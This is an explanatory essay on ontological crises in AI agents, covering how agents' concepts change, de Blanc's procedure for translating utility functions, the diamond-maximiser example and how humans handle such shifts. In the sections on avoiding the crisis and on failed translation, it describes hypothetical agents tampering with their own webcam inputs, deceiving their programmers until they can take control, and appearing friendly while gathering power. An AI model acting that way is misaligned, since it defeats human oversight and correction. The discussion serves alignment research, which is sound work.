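# Ontological crises and how new concepts enter an agent's beliefs

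## What an ontology is and the ways it can change

An agent's ontology is the set of states, variables and entities it uses to describe the world. An agent here is anything that acts to achieve a goal, whether a person or a computer program. Its beliefs, and usually its goals, are about the items in its ontology. An ontology changes when the agent acquires, drops or replaces concepts, and a goal stated in the old concepts may not be well defined in the new ones. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this problem an ontological crisis. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have also studied the related problem of how an agent should incorporate a new concept into its beliefs.

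### The philosopher's, the engineer's and the agent's ontology

In philosophy, ontology is the study of existence. Its questions include what "being" means and what general sorts of thing there are (Craig, 1998, *Ontology*). A philosopher who asks whether numbers exist wants the true answer, but an agent's ontology can be entirely wrong and still be its ontology. For example, a sailor whose chart shows an island that isn't there will still steer around it. Craig also describes a derived usage that is much closer to the agent's case, in which the ontology of a theory is the things that would have to exist for the theory to be true. An agent's ontology is, roughly, the ontology of the theory it acts on.

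In software engineering, an ontology is something people build. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems* describes it as an inventory of categories in a formal language, which its makers judge by how useful it is in computation, not by whether the categories really exist. Gruber (2009), in *Ontology*, says it typically contains classes, attributes and relationships, and distinguishes it from a database schema, which lays out how one particular store holds its data. For instance, a customer number identifies a row in a table but doesn't describe the customer, so it belongs in the schema and not in the ontology. Engineers write ontologies largely so that different systems can exchange data. An ontology in the agent-theoretic sense doesn't have to be written down, and requires only distinctions that the agent's beliefs and choices depend on.

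Some writers define those distinctions in terms of objects. LessWrong's *Ontology*, a reference page on a web forum that hosts much of the discussion of these problems, treats an ontology as a collection of sets of possible objects. For a given person, "chair" is the set of real or possible things that person would group together as chairs. This fits easily with a definition by states, because for someone who has the set of chairs, a hall with a chair and a hall without one are different states of the world.

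### States, credences and utilities

Suppose a program looks after a night light in a child's bedroom and cannot see into the room. Its ontology has two states, lit and dark. An agent's state space is the set of states it distinguishes.

A credence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that an agent gives to a claim, and a credence function c assigns these numbers. The program might have c(lit) = 0.7 and c(dark) = 0.3. The usual rules, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, require that the states exclude one another, together cover every case, and have credences that sum to 1. A proposition is then the set of states in which it is true, and its credence is the sum of the credences of those states. Two states give four propositions, which are "lit", "dark", "lit or dark" (certain), and the empty set (impossible).

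A utility function u gives each possible state or outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. If the program's task is to keep the lamp on, we can set u(lit) = 1 and u(dark) = 0. Doing nothing has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. If the program can send a signal that is certain to switch the lamp on, and sending it reduces utility by 0.1, then sending it has an expected utility of 0.9, so the program should send it.

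Neither function can be defined until the states are listed. The function c has no value for the proposition that the lamp gives a warm light rather than a cold one, which is different from a credence of 0 or 0.5. Likewise, u has no value for warm or cold light, so the program is not indifferent between them. Indifference would mean giving both the same number.

This dependence holds in decision theory generally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) reports the standard view that an agent's beliefs and its desires or values completely determine what it chooses, though it notes that some dispute this. Since Leonard Savage's work of 1954, decision theorists have commonly written the choice as a table. In an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, the rows are living on a boat and staying in one's home town, the columns are the boat being seaworthy and the boat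 not being seaworthy, and the cells hold the outcomes, such as life on a boat with storm damage. The theory takes the row and column headings as given, so someone has to supply them before anything can be calculated.

### Learning a fact and changing the ontology

Within a fixed state space there is a standard account of learning, conditionalisation: on learning E, and nothing more, an agent's new credence in any proposition X should be

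c′(X) = c(X and E) / c(E), provided that c(E) is above 0.

Pettigrew (2022) illustrates the rule in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?* with a friend, Jan, who is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. If your credences in these are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and you learn that Jan is not a conservative, your credence that Jan is a liberal rises to 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. You set your credence in the excluded state to zero and scale up the rest by a common factor, so any remaining states that were equally likely stay equally likely.

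Now suppose that you learn nothing new about Jan but pick up the concept "leftist", which you had never used. Before this, you had no credence in "Jan is a leftist", not even a low one, because it was not among the propositions you could consider. Philosophers call this change awareness growth. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson distinguish it from ordinary learning, which constrains your credences over a given space of possibilities, whereas awareness growth revises the space.

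A workable test for whether an agent's ontology has changed is whether the agent could have stated the question beforehand. If its states already distinguished a "yes" from a "no", then finding out the answer is learning, however upsetting the answer may be. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* makes a related distinction between an "ontic shift", such as coming to believe that a particular dog called Fido exists, and an "ontological shift", such as deciding that the whole category of dogs is an illusion. This distinction differs slightly from the test above. If someone had always given the illusion hypothesis a credence of 0.01 and new evidence then persuaded them, they would only have conditionalised. Their ontology would change afterwards, when they needed new terms for the animals in the park.

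An agent may also have a possibility in its state space but be certain that it won't happen, which falls between giving it a low credence and lacking the state altogether. Karni and Vierø's *Reverse Bayesianism* distinguishes this case from growth of the agent's universe, which occurs when the agent discovers new actions or consequences. Discovering a new link between a familiar action and a familiar consequence instead makes the agent take seriously an event it had considered null, meaning that it had zero probability. For example, someone who knows about light switches and fire alarms, and then finds that a particular switch sets off an alarm, has acquired no new concept. Conditionalisation still does not cover the discovery, because the formula would require dividing by zero.

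### Refinement, coarsening, expansion and replacement

Changes of ontology differ in how the old states correspond to the new ones. Pettigrew, like Steele and Stefánsson, works with refinement and expansion, but covering all changes of ontology requires two further kinds.

In a refinement, at least one state splits, and every new state lies inside exactly one old state. Steele and Stefánsson describe a person deciding whether to go to a cinema that shows one foreign film each evening. She considers two languages, French and German, and two genres, thriller and comedy, which makes four states. Then she remembers that her French and German are poor and that her enjoyment will depend on how difficult the language is. Each state splits into a high-difficulty and a low-difficulty version, which makes eight states. If only the French films varied in difficulty, only the French states would split,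 and she would have six. Her old credence in "French thriller" does not determine how she should divide that credence between the two versions.

Coarsening is the reverse change, in which states merge and every old state lies inside exactly one new state. If the cinema starts to put English subtitles on everything, the same filmgoer may stop keeping track of difficulty and return from eight states to four. She can add her old credences to get the new ones. She also loses nothing by merging her utilities, because with subtitles the easy and hard versions are worth the same to her. Merging would be harder if she still rated an easy French comedy at 8 and a hard one at 3, since "French comedy" would then have no single rating until she decided how to weigh the two. Every practical model involves some coarsening. The "possible worlds" in Pettigrew's formal treatment, for example, include only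 enough detail to settle the propositions under consideration.

An expansion adds a state that lies inside none of the old ones. Suppose the filmgoer, starting again with her four states, realises that the film could be a drama. She now has six states. In a refinement, the old list covers every case, though crudely, whereas here her list left out dramas because she had taken thriller and comedy to be the only genres. The same kind of change occurs in economics when a new product goes on sale. In a later paper, Karni and Vierø quote a complaint that Kelvin Lancaster made in 1966 about the consumer theory of his day. In that theory, when the number of goods rises from n to n + 1, a completely new utility function replaces the old one, and the economist can learn nothing about it from a full record of the consumer's preferences among the first n goods. Lancaster called a theory that could not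 use such information "remarkably empty".

The remaining kind of change is replacement, in which the old terms have no exact counterpart among the new. A parent might sort a small child's days into good ones and naughty ones, and later come to describe them by how long the child slept, when she last ate and how much noise there was. The parent finds that the child was short of sleep on some naughty days, short of food on others, and short of both on a few of the good days. The new states therefore neither subdivide "naughty" nor combine to form it. In de Blanc's example, an agent that knows classical physics aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. Its new, quantum ontology may contain no reference to atoms.

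Real changes often combine refinement and expansion. The filmgoer, for example, could think of dramas and of language difficulty at the same moment. Whether a change counts as a refinement or an expansion can also depend on what the old words meant. Pettigrew treats the arrival of "leftist" as an expansion, a fourth option beside liberal, centrist and conservative. For a speaker who had used "liberal" for everybody left of centre, it would instead be a refinement, because it splits an existing option. To classify a change, someone therefore has to specify how the old states correspond to the new ones, which can't be read off the two lists of words.

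Steele and Stefánsson go further and hold that awareness growth is best understood as the replacement of the old possibility space by an entirely new one, even where it looks like a mild refinement. Their reason is that an agent's understanding of a proposition includes how it relates to other propositions, and those relations have changed. On this view, "French" before the filmgoer thought about difficulty and "French" afterwards are not automatically the same proposition. That seems right as a warning against assuming that propositions correspond because they share a label. The four kinds are still useful, because they separate cases like the cinema, where the correspondence is obvious, from cases like the child's days or the atoms, where finding it is the whole difficulty.

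### Explicit and implicit ontologies

The discussion so far has assumed that someone can inspect the list of states, which is possible with an explicit ontology because somebody wrote it down. De Blanc describes a programmer who specifies a utility function "by hand" by assigning a number to each state. This works only if the programmer understands the states, which is usual when the programmer designed the ontology but much less so when an agent learned it from experience.

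Writing the list takes judgement. Someone who builds a model for medical diagnosis out of published studies has to decide whether "heart attack" is one variable or several. One study might report the risk of an attack before age 50, and another the number of attacks over a lifetime. A single variable would combine figures that measure different things, but two variables would need a correlation between them that may not have been published. Still, the decision is written down, so a colleague can object to it.

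An implicit ontology is one that nobody wrote. It is the way a learned system divides up its own computation, that is, which features of its input it keeps and which it treats alike. Suppose a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers that training has adjusted, controls the night light from sensor readings. One can try to write the whole computation F as two steps, F(x) = R(O(x)), where O turns the readings x into an internal description and R reasons from that description to an action. The ontology would then be the vocabulary of O. But a network with twelve layers can be cut after the third layer or after the ninth, each cut gives a different O, and nothing in the network marks one of them as correct. There may also be no correct cut, because describing and reasoning may happen together in every layer.

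A system's output is also not a reliable guide to the concepts it uses internally. Gruber points out that a program can use an ontology's terms to communicate without using them to encode what it knows. For example, a network that reports whether a lamp is "lit" or "dark" might internally track only the total brightness of the room. The lamp's state and the room's brightness would match in every test at night, but on a sunny morning the network would report a dark lamp as lit.

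*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* divides the ways of finding out what concepts a system has into those that work from outside the system and those that work from inside. From outside, one can ask the system, provided it is honest, has a language and already shares at least the outline of one's ontology. If it has no language, one has to guess from its behaviour, as dog owners do when they wonder whether their dog has any concept of a human being. From inside, researchers can examine the system's internal representations directly, an approach called interpretability. According to the essay, interpretability may fail because the idea is confused, the engineering is too hard or the system does not cooperate.

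Changes are also harder to spot in a learned system. Someone has to edit the list of states to add one to an explicit model, but a learned system gains one when further training changes some of its parameters, and its reports may still use the same two words.

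## The ontological crisis: a goal defined in terms the agent no longer uses

Programmers can state a goal only in terms they already have, and they cannot know in advance which terms a capable agent will end up using. De Blanc's argument that such an agent can reach an ontological crisis has four premises:

1. The agent's goal refers to the states or objects of its present ontology.
2. The agent may upgrade or replace that ontology.
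3. The old goal need not have a definite meaning in the new ontology.
4. Until it has one, the agent cannot make plans to achieve the goal.

Planning stops because the agent's utility function U covers only the states in its old ontology, O₀, and not those in its new one, O₁. The expected utility of an action a is the sum of P(s | a) × U(s) over every state s that might result, where P(s | a) is the probability of s if the agent does a. After the change, those states belong to O₁, where U is undefined, so the sum is undefined too. The agent can still predict what each action would do, but it cannot rank the results.

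A designer could avoid this problem by never letting the agent change its ontology, but de Blanc thinks such an agent would not be very powerful. He considers an agent that starts with an ontology its programmers understand and improves on it later.

The agent in his temperature example is of this kind, and its goal loses its meaning when a quantum model replaces the classical one. Physicists have a definition of temperature that works in quantum theory, but they had to work it out, and the classical definition does not imply it. The example is also a fairly easy one. *Ontological Crises* (2018), a blog post, points out that writers on the subject usually pick cases where people can more or less see how they would want the crisis to end.

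The crisis need not be sudden. De Blanc expects a practical agent to spread its credence over many ontologies at once, and he expects an automatic procedure to translate the programmer's utility function into all of them before anyone switches the agent on. He proposes one such procedure, which computes a correspondence between the states of two ontologies, but calls it ad hoc.

### The diamond maximiser

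*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes the problem as finding the goal's terms in the agent's model of the world, and calls it ontology identification. People state their goals in notions like "money" or "flourishing humans", which are hard to define. To set that difficulty aside, Soares and Fallenstein use the goal of producing diamond, which looks easy to define. The entry *Ontology identification problem* in Arbital, an online reference work, develops the example at length and defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms with covalent bonds (bonds in which atoms share electrons) to four other carbon atoms.

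Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. Their agent's model represents each atom as an object with a code for its element (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it bonds to. The utility function assigns a number to every arrangement of atoms by counting the objects with code 6 whose list contains exactly four other objects with code 6.

The definition may produce counts that the person who wrote it didn't want. For example, each molecule of neopentane, a gas at room temperature, counts as one unit of diamond because its central carbon atom bonds to four other carbon atoms. This is an ordinary mistake in writing down a goal, not an ontological crisis, because the definition still determines a count.

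Then the agent learns that atoms have nuclei. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, and no type-6 objects. All carbon nuclei have six protons. Most also have six neutrons (carbon-12), but about 1.1 per cent have seven (carbon-13) and a trace have eight (carbon-14). Intuitively, the agent should now look for nuclei with the right composition and carry on. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and says nobody has a formula for it. Two rebindings seem natural. One takes "carbon" to mean any nucleus with six protons, and the other requires six neutrons as well.

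| Atom | Old definition | Six protons | Six protons and six neutrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon-12 inside a pure carbon-12 diamond | counts | counts | counts |
| Carbon-12 in graphite, bonded to three others | does not count | does not count | does not count |
| Carbon-12 at the centre of a pure carbon-12 neopentane molecule | counts | counts | counts |
| Carbon-14 bonded to four carbon-12 atoms | does not distinguish isotopes | counts | does not count |
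| Carbon-12 bonded to three carbon-12 atoms and one carbon-13 | does not distinguish isotopes | counts | does not count |

The old definition settles questions about bonding, and both rebindings preserve its answers, but it leaves open every question that depends on neutrons. Whether the agent counted carbon-14 as carbon in the past depends on how it recognised carbon, so we can't assume that it always did and should therefore continue. An agent that identified carbon by its chemical reactions would have included carbon-14, while one that weighed atoms precisely might have excluded it.

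The choice would affect what the agent does. Under the narrower reading, an atom counts only if it and its four neighbours are all carbon-12. In a natural diamond with randomly placed isotopes, about 95 per cent of interior atoms (0.989⁵) would count. An agent maximising that count would therefore have a reason to purify its carbon, while an agent using the broader reading would not.

A better definition would not necessarily have avoided the problem. An older version of the example on LessWrong defines a carbon atom as any nucleus containing six protons, which settles the isotopes. But someone then has to define a proton, and if that definition mentions quarks, the same question arises about whatever quarks may turn out to consist of. Arbital notes that people have known about quantum fields for less than a century, which is not long enough to be confident that physics will not change again.

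For a practical agent, the trouble would probably start when it reorganised its model to save computing time, long before it discovered any new physics. LessWrong's tutorial on the diamond maximiser distinguishes not knowing what diamond ultimately is from not knowing where the agent's model represents it. Programmers might show the agent graphite and diamond through a webcam and note which parts of the model respond. If the agent then reorganised its model, they would have to search for those parts again, even though their understanding of diamond had not changed.

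### Ways of avoiding the crisis

De Blanc considers defining utility over the agent's percepts (the inputs it receives), because the set of possible inputs stays the same whatever the agent comes to believe about atoms. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, works this way and maximises the reward signal it expects to receive. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because a designer cares about changes in the world, and the signal is only a proxy for them. Arbital's version of the objection is that an agent rewarded for pictures of diamonds could take control of its own webcam and feed it pictures.

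Soares and Fallenstein argue that punishing the agent for interfering with its inputs would only give it an incentive to deceive its programmers until it was powerful enough to take control. A smaller difficulty is that the set of possible inputs stays fixed only while the sensors do. De Blanc lists replacing an agent's sensors among the problems he leaves unsolved.

The next option is to forbid the agent from changing its ontology. Arbital describes "AIXI-atomic", an agent that considers only universes made of classical atoms, so that the diamond count always applies. The agent can still make predictions, even though our universe is not among its hypotheses, because universes of classical atoms can contain computers. Once it sees the results of quantum experiments, the simplest hypothesis that fits them is that an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics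 and sending the output to the agent's webcam. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined universe outside the simulation. It is unclear what the agent would do to the diamonds in our universe.

This objection is worse than it first looks, because letting the agent believe in quarks doesn't help if the utility function stays as it was. Suppose the function returns the same constant k for every universe made of quarks, since it finds no type-6 objects there. Let q be the agent's credence that it lives in such a universe, and D(a) the diamond it expects from action a if it does not. The expected utility of a is then

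q × k + (1 − q) × D(a).

If the agent's actions don't change q, the first term is the same for every action, so the agent chooses by D(a) alone, even if q is 0.999999. Arbital concludes that the agent behaves identically whether it gives quark universes no probability or gives them all the same utility. In both cases it acts only for the sake of universes in which carbon atoms are fundamental.

A more flexible proposal lets the agent build any model it likes but requires it to judge outcomes in its original terms. The programmers would leave U unchanged, and the agent would use a function φ from O₁ to O₀ to translate each predicted state s, which would then have utility U(φ(s)). But choosing φ is the same problem as before, because someone still has to decide whether φ maps a carbon-14 nucleus to a type-6 object.

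One candidate for φ is the process by which the agent formed its old picture of the world. A commenter on *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, an essay discussed below, suggests joining this process with the one that leads from the picture to a judgement of value. The result is a function from the world to value. This would work for familiar cases, but it also carries over every way in which the old perception could go wrong. If a convincing imitation would have produced "diamond" in the old picture, the imitation is now worth as much as diamond, which is close to the problem with the webcam.

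An agent that asks its programmers whenever it is unsure has to know what a programmer is, as LessWrong's tutorial points out. If its instructions describe programmers in terms of carbon atoms and it now finds only quantum fields, this safeguard fails at the same time as the goal.

Other critics go after the assumption that the goal must be a function of an ontology's basic states at all. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* recommends a framework due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which the agent assigns desirability directly to any event it can think about, whether the event concerns tables or quarks. If A and B cannot both happen, then their desirabilities must satisfy

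V(A or B) = [P(A) × V(A) + P(B) × V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

The framework does not require a list of complete physical states, so new physics does not automatically remove the events V assigns values to. A reviewer of the essay agrees that ontology is a real problem but finds only a hint of a solution, because the framework does not explain what language describes the events or how observations should change their desirability. This seems fair, since an agent could keep the value it assigns to "there is a diamond here" but would still need to learn how that event relates to nuclei.

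One reader makes a blunter complaint in the comments on Arbital's entry, calling the problem an artefact of the toy example. Hardly anyone proposes to write "diamond" into an advanced agent by hand. If an agent learned from its perceptions what a programmer is, it can presumably use the same mechanism to work out what a programmer is under a new physical theory. The same reader grants that there is some real problem in getting agents to care about things in the outside world. The complaint counts against treating AIXI-atomic as a forecast, but it doesn't resolve the isotope question, because a learner can't work out from experience with ordinary carbon which isotopes its teachers would want included.

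### What an agent might do when translation fails

De Blanc's premise about planning concerns plans for the agent's original goal. A program may well keep acting, as AIXI-atomic would. AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong asked how bad the consequences could be. In one of his examples, an agent that maximises pleasure over time learns about relativity, which says that a fast-moving clock runs slow. At 80 per cent of the speed of light, a person who lives for 60 years by her own clock lives for 100 years by a clock on Earth. If "time" now means Earth time, the agent has a reason to accelerate happy people, because their pleasure would last longer by that measure. If it means each person's own time up to a fixed date on Earth 50 years away, the agent has a reason to stop people from moving, because a person travelling at that speed would have only 30 years.

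Armstrong considers the most complete failure, in which the agent can no longer make sense of the world, harmless, so his ranking of the outcomes does not follow the size of the failure. This failure is also very unlikely, since the agent's own observations and deductions probably led it to change its ontology. He rates the danger as low if the agent understands the world but cannot influence its new utility, because such an agent would most likely do nothing. An agent could end up in this position if its new utility function gave wildly different values to states of a chaotic system that differ only in microscopic detail.

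The danger is very high when the new goal is alien but still something the agent can influence. Almost any goal gives an agent reasons to gather power and to appear friendly until it can take over, and the only mitigating factor is that people might notice such a bizarre goal. He considers the danger greatest when the new goal resembles the old one with a lot of noise added, because people would find the change hard to detect. With only a little noise, he still rates the danger as high because human values are complex and a slightly altered goal could leave out something important, though some precautions might survive.

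Replies to Armstrong disputed the reassuring end of this scale. An agent's utility might depend only on moving one speck of dust by a micrometre on a distant planet that probably doesn't exist. The agent would still have a reason to take control of everything within reach, in case the planet is there. Armstrong answered that he meant values that are impossible to influence, not just difficult. But an agent can rarely be certain that something is impossible, and a small probability is enough to decide between actions that are otherwise equal. Even if every action had exactly the same expected utility, expected utility theory wouldn't make the agent choose to do nothing. Another reply was that parts of the program, such as a memory manager, could keep performing their own narrow tasks after the main goal had stopped guiding them.

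The dust-speck objection holds only for an agent that maximises expected utility. The whole ranking is based on argument rather than tests of real systems.

### Whether humans have ontological crises

Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) begins with a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. The robot's model of the world contains everyday objects, and its utility function takes a list of them as input. When a prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics, the function receives particles instead of coins, and the program crashes.

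Dai argues that human values have the same weakness. In people's everyday models, the world contains oneself, other people and inert matter, and pain is something like a label on a person, which has no counterpart in physics. As far as Dai can tell, people avoid this crisis because they never replace their everyday ontology with physics, and only add rules for consulting physics in limited circumstances. A nurse can calculate a dose of painkiller without deciding which movements of particles constitute pain. Dai doubts that this will still work if people can one day copy themselves or merge their minds.

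LessWrong's entry on ontological crises gives loss of faith in God as a clear human example. Dai disagrees, arguing that a world without gods is a special case of the believer's old ontology, with the number of gods set to zero. Dai is right if the test is whether the agent could have stated the question beforehand, since a believer can usually understand the claim that there is no God. Losing faith may still badly upset someone's values if they all rested on what God wants, but the cause is then a changed belief within the same ontology.

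Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes a method for recovering from an ontological crisis. In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, he imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Picturing particles gives them no warm feeling, so they may conclude that the universe contains no real heat. Yudkowsky replies that they can accept the fact that heat is moving particles and still reject the value judgement that only fundamental heat is worth having. His rule is that when X turns out to consist of Y, one should by default feel about Y as one felt about X.

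The rule is not enough by itself in harder cases. If people had valued the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one thing, they would have to decide whether both still count. If they had come to believe that heat was good because of a fluid called caloric, Yudkowsky would have them go back to their original feeling about warmth rather than look for the nearest thing to caloric. He also concedes that someone who stopped valuing warmth would be just as consistent, so consistency alone does not require people to follow the rule.

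Dai is less confident that a good answer exists. Evolution put human models together piecemeal, and there may be no way to translate them that is principled enough for people who dislike moral arbitrariness. One commenter on Dai's essay suggests that humanity may have "lucked out" with values that are easier to formalise than those of most possible minds, but there is little evidence for this because we have no other minds to compare. Another commenter thinks that the problem has too many solutions, since countless translations would keep the robot collecting change. If so, recovery involves choosing among these translations, but doesn't require a special method or much luck.

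The remaining explanation is that human values were never precise enough for a change of ontology to break them. *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016) treats imperfect utility functions as a feature that lets people survive such changes. Dai offers some support in a follow-up essay, *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans*, observing that human utility seems only partly defined even in everyday terms. For example, Dai can only answer "I don't know" when asked to compare outcomes involving unimaginably large numbers of people.

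This explanation fits ordinary experience best. Learning about atoms does not stop anyone from enjoying an apple, because nobody's liking for apples depended on apples being fundamental. But leaving a value imprecise only postpones decisions about what it covers. Arbital compares carbon-14 to a chimpanzee, which has many of the mental parts of a person but not all of them. Anyone who restates "I care about persons" in terms of those parts has to include chimpanzees or leave them out. A commenter on Dai's essay raises a similar question about someone who wants to give everyone's views equal weight in a world where people can copy themselves. A person who believes in "one person, one vote" would still have to decide whether a thousand copies of the same person should have one vote or a thousand.

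## Carrying a utility function from an old ontology to a new one

If a goal can be translated in many ways, an agent needs a rule for choosing one. De Blanc's rule is to choose the translation under which the old and new models best predict each other, then use it to carry the utilities over to the new model.

### De Blanc's procedure

De Blanc starts with two finite models, O₀ and O₁, of the same environment. At each time step the agent takes an action x, the world enters a state that the agent can't see directly, and the agent receives an observation. Each model has a list of states, a matrix Tˣ for each action that gives the probability of each next state from each current state, and a matrix A that gives the probability of each observation in each state. The two models have the same actions and observations but different states.

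1. Write a map φ from the new states to the old ones. It may be probabilistic, so that a new state corresponds to one old state with probability 0.6 and to another with probability 0.4.
2. Write a second map ψ from the old states to the new ones. De Blanc calls it φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse.
3. Compare the dynamics. Translate a new state into the old model with φ, apply an action there, and translate the result back with ψ. The outcome should match the new model's own prediction, so ψT₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ. In the other direction, φT₁ˣψ should be close to T₀ˣ.
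4. Compare the observations. A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁ψ close to A₀.
5. Add up all the mismatches, and adjust φ and ψ to make the total as small as possible.
6. Give each new state s the average utility of the old states it maps to: U′(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U(t), summed over the old states t.

The measure of mismatch is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution P and an approximation Q, it is the sum of P(i) × ln(P(i) / Q(i)) over the outcomes i. It is zero when P and Q are identical, and infinite when Q rules out something that P allows. De Blanc treats each model's own matrices as the truth and the translated ones as the approximation. (His printed formula has an extra map in the observation terms, which makes the matrix sizes incompatible, but his description in words gives the version above.)

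His program uses hill-climbing to find the maps. It starts from random values, makes small changes and keeps the improvements. The search can stop at a local optimum, where no small change helps even though a better solution exists elsewhere, so he runs it several times.

This approach is based on the idea that two models of the same reality should resemble each other. If they are isomorphic, meaning that renaming the states of one turns it into the other, φ should be that renaming, and if they are nearly isomorphic, φ should be nearly a renaming. De Blanc also requires φ to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of their states.

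### The corridor

In the only example he runs, an agent is in a corridor that it believes has four places. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places.

The best of ten runs produced a map that matches the new ends to the old ends and splits the new middle place almost evenly between the two old middle places. The table gives the resulting utilities for de Blanc's goal and for a variation in which the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four old places.

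| New place | Old place under φ | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should still go to the right end, as de Blanc expected. He allows that someone might conceivably prefer it to stop one step short, because the corridor is longer than it thought. He also observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. That is true at the ends but overstated for the new middle place, which maps back to itself with a probability of only about 0.28 and otherwise to one of its neighbours.

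The corridor is an easy test because the right end has its own observation in both models, so an agent could have pursued the same goal simply by going wherever it sees the right-hand wall. De Blanc does not try the method on his own example of temperature in a quantum model, and he says it is not computationally tractable for large ontologies.

### A lamp that can be dim

Suppose someone gives the night-light program a light sensor. In its old model, the sensor reads "light" with probability 0.9 when the lamp is lit (utility 1) and 0.1 when it is dark (utility 0). The program then adopts a model with three states, in which the sensor reads "light" with probability 0.9 when the lamp is bright, 0.58 when it is dim and 0.1 when it is dark.

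Bright maps to lit, and dark maps to dark. Let p be the probability that dim maps to lit. Considering only the sensor, the old model gives the right prediction for a dim lamp if

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.58,

which gives p = 0.6. The utility of dim is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. Offered a choice between a dim lamp for certain and an even chance of bright or dark, the program would take the dim lamp, since 0.6 is more than 0.5. Had p been 0.4, it would have gambled.

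However, the figure of 0.6 describes the sensor, not what anyone wants. If the sensor read "light" for a dim lamp 82 per cent of the time, p would be 0.9, and the utility of dim light would rise by half even though the room was no brighter. A parent who wants the child to be able to find the door might rate dim light at 0.2, while one who only wants to keep the monsters away might rate it at 1. The value p is also not a credence in the ordinary sense, because the program's model already specifies that the lamp is dim, and there is no further fact about whether it is "really" lit.

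### Maps that preserve predictions and lose the goal

In a variant without the sensor, the program has a single action, which flips the lamp. The old model's states are "lit" and "dark", and the new model's are "current" and "no current". In both models, flipping the lamp always switches it to the other state.

| New state | Correct map | Swapped map |
|---|---|---|
| Current | lit, utility 1 | dark, utility 0 |
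| No current | dark, utility 0 | lit, utility 1 |
| Mismatch in the dynamics | 0 | 0 |

The swapped map scores as well as the correct one on de Blanc's measure. Suppose current is flowing and the program translates this as "dark". When it toggles the lamp, the old model predicts "lit", which translates back to "no current", and the current does stop. A search from random starting values is equally likely to arrive at either map. With the swapped map, the program would keep the lamp off all night without ever making a wrong prediction.

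Observations can break the tie. If the sensor reads "light" with probability 0.9 when there is current and 0.1 when there isn't, the swapped map reverses these probabilities. That adds about 1.76 to the mismatch for each state in each direction, or about 7.0 in total, while the correct map still scores 0. A broken sensor that read "light" half the time in either state would not help. A second action could also break the tie, such as one that always switches the lamp on. This action leads to lit from either state, but under the swapped map it would have to lead to dark.

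The program might also have the map between the two ontologies already. An agent usually adopts a new ontology for a reason, and the reason often includes a correspondence with the old one. For example, a program that adopted "current" because it learned that current makes lamps shine does not need to work out the map from the dynamics. De Blanc's requirement that labels should not matter discards this information.

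But observations only help to separate states that look different. Suppose the new ontology distinguishes visible light from infrared, and the sensor responds equally to both. A map that sends both to "lit" preserves every prediction the old model could make. The program may then fit an infrared lamp and assign full utility to the result, although the child is still in the dark. More generally, the quantity that the search minimises does not depend on the utility function, so De Blanc's procedure would choose the same φ for a program whose utility was highest with the lamp off.

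A map can also lose detail in a goal. Suppose the program's old model had five brightness levels, from 0 to 4, and its utility increased with brightness. A map that assigns ten new levels to each old one would give levels 40 and 49 the same utility, so the program would have no reason to turn the lamp up past 40. A probabilistic map could smooth out the jumps in utility between these groups of ten, but whether it did would again depend on the dynamics and the sensor.

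Readers raised other doubts in a forum thread, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*. One considered it "doomed or at least highly premature" to look for specific algorithms while so many philosophical questions about ontologies remain open. Another asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which gives a different answer if P and Q are swapped. For example, the divergence between an even chance and a 90:10 chance is 0.51 if the even chance is the true distribution and 0.37 if it is the approximation. This asymmetry matters less here because de Blanc's total includes both directions of translation, so swapping the old and new models doesn't change it. The choice of measure still affects which φ is chosen when no map is perfect, and de Blanc doesn't defend it.

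In some cases preserving predictions is enough. In *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) argues that ontological crises are several problems of different difficulty, and that the easiest are those with a bridge law, which links a term in one theory to a term in another. For example, if being hot always goes with one kind of molecular motion and being cold with another, as in the molecular theory of heat, an agent can replace each old term with its counterpart.

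Pärnpuu considers multiple realisability a harder problem. Pain, for example, may be one physical state in a human and a different one in a chimpanzee. De Blanc's approach can accommodate several physical versions of pain, because φ can map any number of new states to the same old state. The difficulty is deciding whether a state in a creature unlike the known cases, such as an octopus, should also be mapped to pain.

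### Constantin's maps between networks of concepts

Sarah Constantin, on her blog srconstantin (2015), treats an ontology as a network of concepts. Some concepts generalise others, as "animal" generalises dogs, snakes and fish, and some combine others, as "unicorn" combines a horse with a horn. A situation activates concepts directly or through inference. The agent evaluates the situation by multiplying each concept's activation by the value the agent places on that concept, then adding up the results. The state of the world therefore has no separate utility.

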